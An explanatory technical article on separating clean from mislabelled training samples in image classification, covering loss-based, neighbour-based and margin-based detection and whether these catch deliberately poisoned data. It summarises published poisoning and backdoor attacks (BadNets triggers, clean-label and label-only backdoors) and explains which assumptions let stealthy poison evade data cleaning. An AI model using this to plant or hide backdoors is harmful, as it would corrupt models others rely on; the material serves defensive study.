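# Separating clean from noisy training samples, and whether the methods work on poisoned data

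## Label noise, poisoned data and the task of splitting a training set

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels. In image classification, each example is a picture labeled with the name of a class, and the trained model has to classify pictures that were not in the training data. The labels come from paid annotators, from text found next to a picture on the web, or from other software, and some of them are wrong. Researchers call these accidental errors label noise. In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters training data to change what the trained model does.

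Some methods for handling label noise split the training set into samples treated as clean and samples treated as suspect, then train on the two groups differently. Splitting does not require knowing why a label is wrong, so practitioners might hope that it also catches poisoned samples.

A clean sample has an untouched input and the right label. A noisy sample has a label that is wrong by accident. In a poisoned sample, someone has deliberately changed the input, the label or both to alter the trained model. A picture of a truck labeled "deer" could be noisy or poisoned, and nobody can tell which from the picture alone.

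### The training set and the loss

A labelled training set is a list of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is one of K class labels. A classifier takes an input and returns K probabilities that add up to one, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The last layer of a neural network classifier produces K numbers called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all K exponentials.

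Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the recorded label. Suppose that, for an image of a truck, a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "truck" and 0.01 to "deer". The loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 if the recorded label is "truck" and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 if it is "deer". A high loss therefore means that the network's prediction does not match the label, and either may be wrong.

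### Kinds of label noise

Most research on label noise uses errors that the researchers added themselves. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a transition matrix T to describe the usual ways of adding them, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a sample of true class i is labeled j.

In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. At noise rate ε, a sample keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets each of the other K − 1 labels with probability ε/(K − 1). With ten classes and ε = 0.4, 60% of truck images are still labeled "truck", and about 4.4% get each wrong label. The correct label is still more than thirteen times as common as any single wrong one.

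In asymmetric noise, also called pair noise, all the mislabeled samples in a class get the label of one other class. At the same rate of 0.4, 60% of trucks are still labeled as trucks and 40% are labeled as, say, automobiles, so the correct label has only a thin majority. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) points out that the wrong labels are also visually plausible, which makes this type of noise harder still.

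Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from input to input. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) writes the noise rate as a function of the input x, whereas symmetric noise has a single constant rate and asymmetric noise has one rate per class. For example, a blurred image of a truck may have a 50% chance of a wrong label while a sharp one has almost none.

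To study real human labeling errors, Wei and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, relabel the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Three workers labeled each picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions of the labels. Taking the majority vote leaves 9.03% of labels wrong, and taking one worker's answer for each picture leaves 17% to 18% wrong. The "worst" version uses a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one, which makes 40.21% of its labels wrong, so it is more useful for testing methods under heavy noise than for representing normal annotation. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of pictures but were all correct on only 59.79%. On the remaining 0.5% or so, roughly 240 pictures, they all chose the same wrong class, so a vote can't correct those labels.

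The label errors in CIFAR-10N look like a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise. Images in each class are mislabeled mostly as one or a few similar classes, and the remaining errors are spread over the other classes. Trucks and automobiles are confused most often, at a rate of about 25% to 30% according to Wei and colleagues. Their tests also showed that the errors depend on the individual image, which neither type of synthetic noise accounts for. In CIFAR-100N, a companion set with 100 finer classes, some images have more than one defensible label, so it is not always clear whether a label is wrong.

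Other datasets recur in this research. The figures below are those of Wei and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 for training | 10 | 9%, 17–18% or 40%, by version |
| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 for training | 100 | 40% |
| Animal-10N | 50,000 for training | 10 | 8% |
| Food-101N | 310,000 in all | 101 | about 20%, estimated |
| Clothing1M | 1 million in all | 14 | about 38%, estimated |
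| WebVision | 2.44 million for training | 1,000 | unknown |
| Red Mini-ImageNet | 50,000 for training | 100 | 0–80%, set by its makers |

The estimates for Food-101N and Clothing1M are based on a subset of each with verified labels. Nobody can count how many errors a method finds across either full dataset, so researchers mostly compare the accuracy of the trained models.

### Kinds of poison

An attacker can change labels, inputs or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by which of these the attacker changes and, separately, by whether the goal is to lower overall accuracy, cause one chosen error or plant a backdoor.

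*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack with the first goal, in which the attacker targets the spam filter SpamBayes by stuffing junk messages with words from legitimate mail. The messages are correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and begins to block real mail. An attacker who controls only the labels can pursue the same goal. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) chooses label flips so that wrong labels have much the same loss as right ones. Careless flipping is less effective. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that it may take a large percentage of poisoned samples to lower overall accuracy.

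An attacker who wants to cause a single error needs far less poisoned data. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) chose one test picture, say of a fish, for a dog-versus-fish classifier to get wrong. They then altered a picture of a dog very slightly, until the network's internal features for it resembled those of the fish. The picture still looked like a dog to a person and kept that label. Such a sample, with an altered input and a label that still looks right, is called a clean-label poison. Adding one to 1,800 ordinary pictures was enough to cause the error. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, and accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2% on average. Only the last layer of the network was trained, which favoured the attacker.

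A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one into a traffic-sign detector by putting stickers, such as a yellow Post-it note, on pictures of stop signs and relabelling the pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained detector then read stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, and its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%. The speed-limit sign is the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs.

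An attacker can plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that changes labels and leaves every picture unchanged. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that flipping 3% of CIFAR-10's labels makes a network classify 99.7% of triggered pictures from the attacked class as the target class. The natural entry points for such a label-only backdoor are crowd-sourced annotation and labels produced by another model.

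An attacker can get altered inputs into a training set more easily, by leaving files on the web for a data-collecting bot or by sending them straight to a system that learns from its users. NIST lists several real incidents in which attackers sent data directly to such a system. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify that family.

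### Score, cut and use

Methods for splitting a training set differ in detail but follow the same basic procedure, which *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) states formally. Each sample i gets a score Sᵢ, higher for samples more likely to be mislabelled, and is marked as noisy if Sᵢ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. How to treat the marked samples is a separate decision.

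The simplest score is the loss. The small-loss rule treats the samples with the lowest loss early in training as clean. It relies on early learning, the tendency of networks to fit patterns shared by many samples before individual wrong labels. Other scores compare a sample's label with the labels of similar samples, or average the network's predictions over all of training.

The cut splits the samples into two groups by their scores. It can take a fixed fraction of the samples, apply one threshold to all of them, or split each class separately. It can also be based on a mixture model, which is a sum of two or more probability curves fitted to the scores, with one curve for each supposed group.

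The practitioner can delete the suspect samples, correct their labels, or use them without their labels in semi-supervised training. Two well-known methods, Co-teaching and DivideMix, each train two networks. In Co-teaching, each network passes a fixed fraction of low-loss samples from every batch to the other network and leaves out the rest. DivideMix fits a mixture model to the losses after each pass through the data, then uses the suspect samples without their labels.

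Dropping a suspect label and keeping the input as unlabelled data does little harm when the errors are accidental, because the inputs are sound and only the labels are wrong. But if an attacker has poisoned the image itself, dropping the label leaves the poison in training. NIST cites attacks that poison a small part of the unlabelled data used by semi-supervised methods, including MixMatch, which DivideMix uses in its second stage.

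### Measuring a split and measuring a model

When researchers know which samples are corrupted, they can evaluate the split directly using precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted samples that are flagged. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a sample, and precision also depends heavily on how rare corruption is.

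A detector's precision depends on how many of the samples are corrupted. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the corrupted samples in a training set of 50,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. With 20,000 wrong labels, it flags 16,000 of them along with 1,500 clean samples, a precision of 0.91. With 1,500 wrong labels, the 3% used in the FLIP attack, it flags 1,200 of them along with 2,425 clean samples. Precision falls to 0.33, so about two of every three flagged samples are clean, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

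AUROC and AUPRC measure the quality of the whole ranking, without requiring a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, regardless of the share of corrupted samples. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that the AUPRC of a random ranking equals the share of corrupted samples, so the baseline is 0.40 in the first case above and 0.03 in the second.

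Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-based measures when one group is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is not the reason to prefer them. They prove that correcting any misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top. The choice should therefore depend on what the ranking is for. A defender who can delete only the top few percent has good reason to use AUPRC. If a single missed poisoned sample is enough to do the damage, AUPRC gives the least weight to the samples that matter most, the corrupted ones far down the list.

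Researchers evaluate the trained model itself with two other numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the attacker's answer. A successful defence keeps clean accuracy high and lowers the attack success rate, though not always to zero. When Dey and Islam trained a network on entirely clean labels, it still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because networks confuse dogs and cats even without an attack. For trucks and deer the figure was 0.1%.

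The measured attack success rate also depends on which test inputs are counted. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success over the whole test distribution, whereas Dey and Islam count only pictures from the class under attack. Taken literally, the broader definition includes pictures that already belong to the target class. With ten equally large classes, a perfectly accurate and harmless model would then have an attack success rate of 10%.

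### Assumptions an attacker need not respect

A method tuned on accidental errors depends partly on the wrong labels being scattered. In a toy problem from Zhang and colleagues, symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels thinly among many right ones, and the right ones gradually pull the classifier towards the true boundary. Human errors are less scattered because they gather where classes look alike, but there they tend to shift a boundary without ruining the model. The flipped labels in BadLabel form clusters deep inside a class, where there are too few right labels nearby to outweigh them.

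The methods also depend on wrong labels being fairly common. A mixture model needs enough corrupted samples to form a visible second group. Most datasets in the table have error rates between 8% and 40%, but the FLIP attack changes only 3% of the labels, and the poisoned dog picture was one in about 1,800 training samples. NIST reports that cleaning the training data works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and is less effective against stealthy attacks.

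The most important assumption is that a corrupted sample's label disagrees with its input, because the loss and most other scores measure that disagreement. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" is mislabeled, but the other poisoned samples pair the same sticker with the same label, so its loss depends on how soon the network learns to associate the two. The altered dog picture from Shafahi and colleagues is labeled "dog", and a person checking it by hand would keep that label.

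## Why wrong labels have a higher loss early in training

The small-loss rule works only if there is a period in training when correct labels already have a low loss and wrong labels do not. Such a period usually exists because most images that look alike share the same correct label.

### A cluster of similar images

A dataset with two classes, truck and automobile, might contain 100 similar pictures of trucks, 80 labeled "truck" and 20 mislabeled "automobile". Early in training, the network gives all 100 the same probability p of being a truck because they look so alike.

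Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy, a sample pushes the network's output toward its label, in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If p is the predicted probability of "truck", a picture labelled "truck" pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and one labelled "automobile" pushes it down with strength p.

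An untrained network gives the correct class a probability p of about 0.5, so every picture has about the same loss, 0.69, and a gradient of about the same size, 0.5. The gradients from the eighty correctly labelled pictures total 40 and raise p, while those from the twenty mislabelled pictures total 10 and lower it, so p rises overall. It rises for the mislabelled pictures too, because they share the features that the network is learning.

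The pull from the 80 right labels balances the pull from the 20 wrong ones at p = 0.8, where 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 both equal 16. Each right label then has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and each wrong label has a loss of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Any threshold between these two losses separates the right labels in the cluster from the wrong ones without error.

Memorisation starts from this balance. The shared features can't lower the average loss any further, but the gradient from each mislabelled picture is still four times as large as that from a correctly labelled one. Only the details peculiar to each picture are left to learn, such as a scratch or a patch of background, and a large network can use them to fit the wrong labels one by one.

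Suppose that 60 of the 100 trucks are labeled "automobile". The same process lowers p to 0.4. The wrong labels then have a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and the right ones −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, so the small-loss rule keeps the 60 wrong labels and rejects the 40 right ones. Loss measures how well a label agrees with the majority label among similar samples, whether or not the label is true. The majority is right only while errors are scattered, so an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can try to give the wrong labels the lower loss.

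With more than two classes, wrong labels have a higher loss as long as the right label is more common among similar images than any single wrong one. Under symmetric noise at a rate of 80% with ten classes, 20% of similar images keep the right label and about 8.9% get each wrong one. A model that predicts these frequencies has a loss of 1.61 on right labels and 2.42 on wrong ones, a smaller gap than at lower noise rates.

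### How researchers found the two phases

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can reach 100% training accuracy on them only by memorising individual samples, as Becker, Konrad and colleagues point out in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

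*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) tested whether networks learn real data the same way they learn noise, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. On real data, the networks first learned simple patterns shared by many examples and only then began to memorise.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) tracks the two phases in a 34-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled pictures. Later it predicted the wrong labels it had been trained on.

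*Coherent Gradients* (2020) generalizes the cluster argument. The gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for single samples, so it is strongest in the directions that many samples share. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measured this agreement, found more of it among correctly labelled samples than among mislabelled ones, and proposes it as the reason the small-loss rule works. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that this explanation holds only at the very beginning of training, while the network still misclassifies most samples. Once the network classifies the ordinary samples correctly, a few difficult ones dominate the gradient. Similarly, in the cluster at p = 0.8, the total gradient from the twenty wrong labels is as large as that from the eighty right ones.

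### What theory guarantees

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves the theorem closest to the cluster example. It assumes that the inputs form tight clusters, that each cluster belongs to one class, and that at most a share ρ of the labels in any cluster is wrong. The errors need not be random. Under these assumptions, after a certain number of steps, gradient descent gives a network that predicts the right class for every training sample, including the mislabelled ones. To fit the wrong labels, the weights have to move much further from their starting values.

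The conditions are narrow, though. The network has one hidden layer, training adjusts only the weights leading into it, and the loss is squared error. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, and ρ may be at most one eighth of the smallest gap between two of them. With two classes at −1 and 1, the limit is 25%, which covers the cluster with 20% wrong labels. With ten classes, the smallest gap is at most 2/9, so the limit is below 3%. In practice, networks can tolerate far more wrong labels. When Li and colleagues corrupted half the labels in MNIST and stopped training early, the network still assigned nearly all the training images to their true classes.

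Liu and colleagues proved that early learning and memorisation occur even in a linear classifier, so neither is peculiar to deep networks. Their data are two tight, round clouds of points, one for each class, in a space with slightly fewer dimensions than there are samples. A coin flip replaces each label with probability Δ, so a share Δ/2 of the labels is wrong, always less than half. As the numbers of samples and dimensions grow, three things become almost certain:

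- The first steps move the classifier towards the true boundary and raise its accuracy on the mislabelled samples.
- Meanwhile, the pull of the correctly labelled samples shrinks and that of the mislabelled ones grows.
- With enough training, the classifier fits every wrong label.

The last step is possible because the many dimensions leave enough directions, unrelated to the true boundary, for storing individual labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar sequence for a neural network. At the end of the first stage, the network fits all the clean samples and none of the noisy ones, and by the end of the second stage it fits the noisy ones too.

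*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that, among samples with the same recorded label, those labeled correctly have a smaller loss than those labeled wrongly if the transition matrix is diagonally dominant, which means roughly that right labels outweigh wrong ones. The result holds only within one recorded label, so a right label in a difficult class may still have a higher loss than a wrong label in an easy one. This is a reason to split each class separately.

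The theorem applies to a network that has reached the lowest possible expected loss, so it can't be used to decide when during training to measure the loss. It also describes label errors by one set of rates per class, which hides where in the class they fall. If a dataset has 1,000 trucks and the only wrong labels are the sixty in the cluster above, 94% of the truck labels are right and the rates look harmless, but inside the cluster the wrong labels have a lower loss than the right ones.

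### When memorisation begins

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, timed both phases in a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They trained it on the 60,000 training images in MNIST after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random wrong digits, and averaged ten runs at each rate. The AUROC columns show how well the loss, averaged over the first 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training set), ranks wrong labels above right ones.

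| Wrong labels | Mislabelled samples still predicted as their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels are memorised | Epoch when 50% are memorised | AUROC, first 10 epochs | AUROC, first 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.957 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.938 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 0.997 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.828 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 0.977 | 0.722 |

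Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began. With 80% of the labels wrong, it then fell from 0.863 to 0.200 by epoch 200, when the network reproduced 96% of the wrong labels. MNIST digits are easy to tell apart and the errors were uniformly random, so these AUROC values are probably close to the highest that loss can give.

With pair noise, some wrong labels match the network's predictions from early in training, so a high loss can't identify them. Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of each digit as the next digit up, and after one epoch the network's predictions already matched 21% of the wrong labels. The network had memorised almost none of these labels. It was mistaking each digit for the next one across the whole class, including correctly labelled images, and that alone would produce a match of about 19%.

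In another test, every training label was replaced with a wrong one. The trained network got 0.5% of test digits right, compared with 10% for random guessing, because it had learned that images of a digit were never labeled as that digit.

The order of learning can also reverse for reasons unrelated to the majority. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some answers replaced at random. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which every update uses the entire training set. They explain that the wrong answers are few, so each gets a larger share of the improvement from an update, and every update repeats the push towards it. In ordinary training, each update uses a small batch with different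 wrong labels, so the effect weakens or disappears. The task probably contributes too, because these networks fitted the whole training set long before they learned the rule of addition, and so at first had to memorise even the right answers.

Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, but the evidence is weak. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after the first epoch, which in full-batch training is a single update. A network that misclassifies 97.14% of images will match about 10.8% of randomly chosen wrong labels without memorising anything, because each misclassification has a one in nine chance of matching. One update later, the network matched 46% of the right labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

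### Gradients during memorisation

If the network must learn separate details to fit each wrong label, the gradients of individual samples should point in increasingly different directions as it memorises these labels. Bathula and Joshi (2026) tested this in *Fisher Rank Inflation* by computing every sample's gradient for the network's last layer. They measured the spread of these gradients by their effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the total variance along the k-th principal direction. The effective rank is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 50 if fifty directions share it equally.

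The effective rank rose while the networks were fitting wrong labels, then fell. For an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 28.88 with clean labels, 62.69 with 20% wrong labels and 97.09 with 60%.

Bathula and Joshi then measured how much removing a single sample lowered the rank at its peak. With half the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 samples that contributed most were mislabelled. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, about 40% of which are wrong, the figure was 94.4%. The AUROC over all the samples was only 0.608, so the ranking is reliable only at the very top. The peak also can't be identified until the rank has fallen.

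### Hard samples and late measurements

A correct label can also have a high loss. Suppose a truck photographed from an odd angle looks more like the automobiles in the dataset, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61, the same as for a mislabelled picture in the first cluster.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) cites research showing that many datasets contain a large share of examples with features that occur only once, which a network has to memorise to predict correctly. Networks memorise ordinary samples as well. Becker and colleagues gave each picture in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, an extra random label. While a network learned only the real classes, they trained one added layer to predict the random labels from its features. The layer got about 70% of them right, so the features must have held details of individual pictures.

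Removing high-loss samples therefore removes rare and difficult samples along with mislabelled ones. Liu and colleagues criticise small-loss selection for this reason. It keeps mostly easy samples that the network already fits, so their gradients are small and learning slows down. The selection may also be too narrow for the network to do well on new data.

The loss also separates wrong labels from right ones poorly when it is measured too late in training. Once the network gives a wrong label in the cluster a probability of 0.95, the loss for that label is 0.05, lower than the 0.22 for right labels at the balance point. In the table, the AUROC at 80% noise drops from 0.977 to 0.722 when the average covers 50 epochs, even though that average still includes the first ten. Measuring later gives the network time to learn the hard clean samples, but also to memorise the wrong labels.

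Once a network has memorised wrong labels, loss can rank samples backwards. Bathula and Joshi compared the correctly labelled samples that had the highest loss with mislabelled samples that the network had memorised, which had very low loss. A small-loss rule would keep the mislabelled samples and reject the correctly labelled ones. Some scores still work after memorisation. Contribution to effective rank separated the two groups correctly, averaging 0.075 for the mislabelled samples and slightly below zero for the correctly labelled ones.

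Without verified labels, a practitioner can't observe memorisation directly but can see its side effects. Baygorrea and Gomes tested Label Wave, a 2024 rule that counts how many training samples change predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls as the network learns the shared patterns and rises as it starts to memorise, so the rule stops training at the first minimum. In its best settings, Label Wave lost at most 1.1 percentage points of test accuracy compared with stopping at the ideal epoch, at noise rates from 20% to 80%.

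## Scores from neighbours, gradients and held-out predictions

Other scores use more than the current loss: the labels of similar samples, the whole course of training, predictions from models not trained on the sample, or the gradient the label produces.

### Labels of nearby samples

A network can turn each picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar pictures. Dey and Islam score sample i by the share of its k nearest neighbours in feature space that have a different label:

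d(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ]

The sum runs over the k neighbours, and the bracket counts 1 when the labels differ. If a picture of a truck is labelled "deer" and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours have other labels, its score is 0.9. The score takes little compute but is coarse, because 20 neighbours allow only 21 values. On CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, 396 samples tied at the maximum of 1.0, so someone with time to check only 200 of them could not have used the score to choose which ones.

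*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) presents SimiFeat, a detector based on the same idea. One version flags a sample whose label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. The other ranks samples with the same recorded label by the fraction of each sample's neighbours that have that label, divided by the length of the vector of fractions for all labels.

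The division matters when some neighbourhoods have more mixed labels than others. Suppose two pictures both show trucks, but the first is wrongly labelled "automobile" and the second is correctly labelled "truck". The first picture's neighbours are 60% "truck" and 40% "automobile", and the second's are 34% "truck", 33% "automobile" and 33% "deer". By raw share, the wrong label scores higher than the right one, at 0.40 against 0.34. After division, the wrong label scores 0.55 and the right one 0.59.

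More neighbours make the vote steadier, but the added ones are further away and more likely to belong to other classes. Zhu and colleagues settled on ten neighbours. Suppose there are two classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and a sample's five nearest neighbours all share its true class 80% of the time. Under Zhu and colleagues' bound, going from five neighbours to twenty then helps only if all twenty share that class more than about 53% of the time.

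Features affect the result at least as much as the choice of k. Zhu and colleagues measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on human labels for CIFAR-10, about 16% of which were wrong. SimiFeat's ranking version reached 0.83 with features from a network pretrained on the same pictures without labels. Two methods described below, confident learning and TracIn, trained their own networks on the noisy labels and reached 0.56 and 0.55. When all three used the same frozen encoder, a pretrained network that is not trained on the labels being checked, SimiFeat scored 0.87, confident learning 0.70 and TracIn 0.82, so much of SimiFeat's lead had come from its features. With features from a network trained to classify CIFAR-100, SimiFeat's F1 on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.60. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) also describes the method as sensitive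 to the feature extractor and the distance measure.

Where most of the nearby labels are wrong, a vote among neighbours flags the correctly labelled samples as noisy, even if the features are good. The small-loss rule fails in the same way.

### Class averages and principal directions

A sample can also be compared with whole classes. Dey and Islam average the feature vectors of all samples labelled c, scale the result to length one and call it the prototype μ꜀. For a sample with features fᵢ, also of length one, the score is

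p(i) = max꜀ ⟨fᵢ, μ꜀⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_yᵢ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, here a measure of similarity. The score is the amount by which the best-matching class beats the recorded one. About 92% of samples scored exactly zero because their own class already matched best, and the rest spread over roughly 4,000 values, so the suspicious end of the ranking has far fewer ties than a neighbour count gives.

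Computing K averages takes almost no compute once the features exist. But the averages include mislabelled samples, so if many trucks are labelled "deer", the deer prototype shifts towards trucks. Dey and Islam reduce this shift by dropping the 20% of each class furthest from its prototype and averaging again. A class made up of several unlike groups is also difficult, because its average may resemble none of them.

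*FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2021) introduced FINE, a method that replaces the average with a direction. For each recorded class, it adds up the matrices zzᵀ of the feature vectors z and takes the first eigenvector u, the direction along which the features are strongest. Each sample's score is ⟨u, z⟩², and here a high value suggests a clean sample. A mixture model then uses the scores to split each class into samples that are probably clean and samples that are probably noisy. The extra computation is small because u can be estimated from a fraction of the data. An eigenvector from 1% of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the one from all of it.

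Kim and colleagues prove how far wrong labels can turn this direction. Take two classes whose true directions are at an angle θ, and let τ be the number of wrong labels in a recorded class divided by the number of right ones. Leaving out terms for random scatter, the error in the direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

3τ cos θ / (1 − τ(sin θ + 3 cos θ))

With 20% wrong labels, τ is 0.25. The bound is 0 when the class directions are at right angles, 0.21 when they are 80 degrees apart, and 0.92 at 60 degrees, where it guarantees almost nothing. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tend to have similar directions, and people confuse them most often.

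In practice, FINE takes its features from the network being trained, so noisy labels affect them too. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that selecting samples by such imperfect features alone works poorly. Their method treats a sample as clean if its label agrees well enough with the network's prediction, or if its neighbours pass the same test.

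### Scores averaged over training

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, record how each sample fares throughout training. At each epoch, a sample's margin is the logit for its recorded label minus the largest other logit. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average over T epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [z_y⁽ᵗ⁾(x) − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾(x)]

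Suppose a truck labelled "automobile" has margins of −3, −2, −1 and 2 over four epochs, and a hard but correctly labelled truck has −1, 1, 2 and 3. By the last epoch the network fits both labels, and the two margins are similar. The average margins over all four epochs, −1 and 1.25, still separate the two examples.

The right threshold depends on the dataset. With 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the clean samples in CIFAR-100 had a negative AUM, while in CIFAR-10 most samples with a negative AUM were mislabelled. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the threshold using samples they mislabel on purpose. They assign a random group of samples, about 4,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, to an invented extra class, which guarantees that these labels are wrong. Any other sample counts as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of this group's AUMs. A second run with a different group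 checks the samples that were relabelled in the first.

Each run stops before the first cut in the learning rate, roughly halfway through normal training, so the two runs together take about as much compute as training one network. They stop early because every epoch after memorisation adds a misleadingly high margin to the average. Under heavy uniform noise, precision and recall were consistently at least 90%. The method did worst at low noise rates on datasets with 100 or 200 classes.

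A related score, EL2N, is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, written as a vector with 1 for that label and 0 elsewhere. For a prediction of 0.9 "truck" and 0.1 "automobile", it is 0.14 if the label is "truck" and 1.27 if it is "automobile". *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages EL2N over training and combines it with neighbour disagreement and the distance to the nearest cluster centre. That last distance measures how unusual a picture is and ignores its label, so an ordinary truck labelled "deer" is still close to the nearest centre.

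Combining scores still gave low precision when label errors were rare. Fang and colleagues' combined method had 96% precision with one of their two networks when 40% of the labels in 100 ImageNet classes were replaced at random. At 5% noise, its recall was above 99%, but its precision was only 20%.

### Predictions from models that did not train on the sample

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so the model can't have memorised the labels of the samples it predicts. The method's inputs are these held-out probabilities and the recorded labels.

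For each class j, confident learning computes a threshold tⱼ, the average predicted probability of class j among the samples labelled j. It treats a sample as truly belonging to class j if the sample's probability for j reaches tⱼ. If a sample reaches several thresholds, it chooses the most probable of those classes. It then tabulates the number of samples by recorded class and supposed true class. Samples off the table's diagonal are suspected errors.

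The thresholds correct for classes that a model predicts too confidently. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "truck" and 0.6 for "automobile". A picture labelled "truck" with probabilities of 0.35 for "truck" and 0.62 for "automobile" counts as a mislabelled automobile. A picture labelled "automobile" with 0.7 for "truck" doesn't count as a truck, even though "truck" is the top prediction, because trucks usually get a higher probability than that. Rescaling the table also gives an estimate of how many errors of each kind the dataset has. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile".

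The method requires training the model several times, and its theory assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. Holding out a sample only prevents the model from memorising that sample's label. If most trucks photographed from one angle are labelled "automobile", a model trained on some of them will make the same mistake on the rest.

### Influence and self-influence

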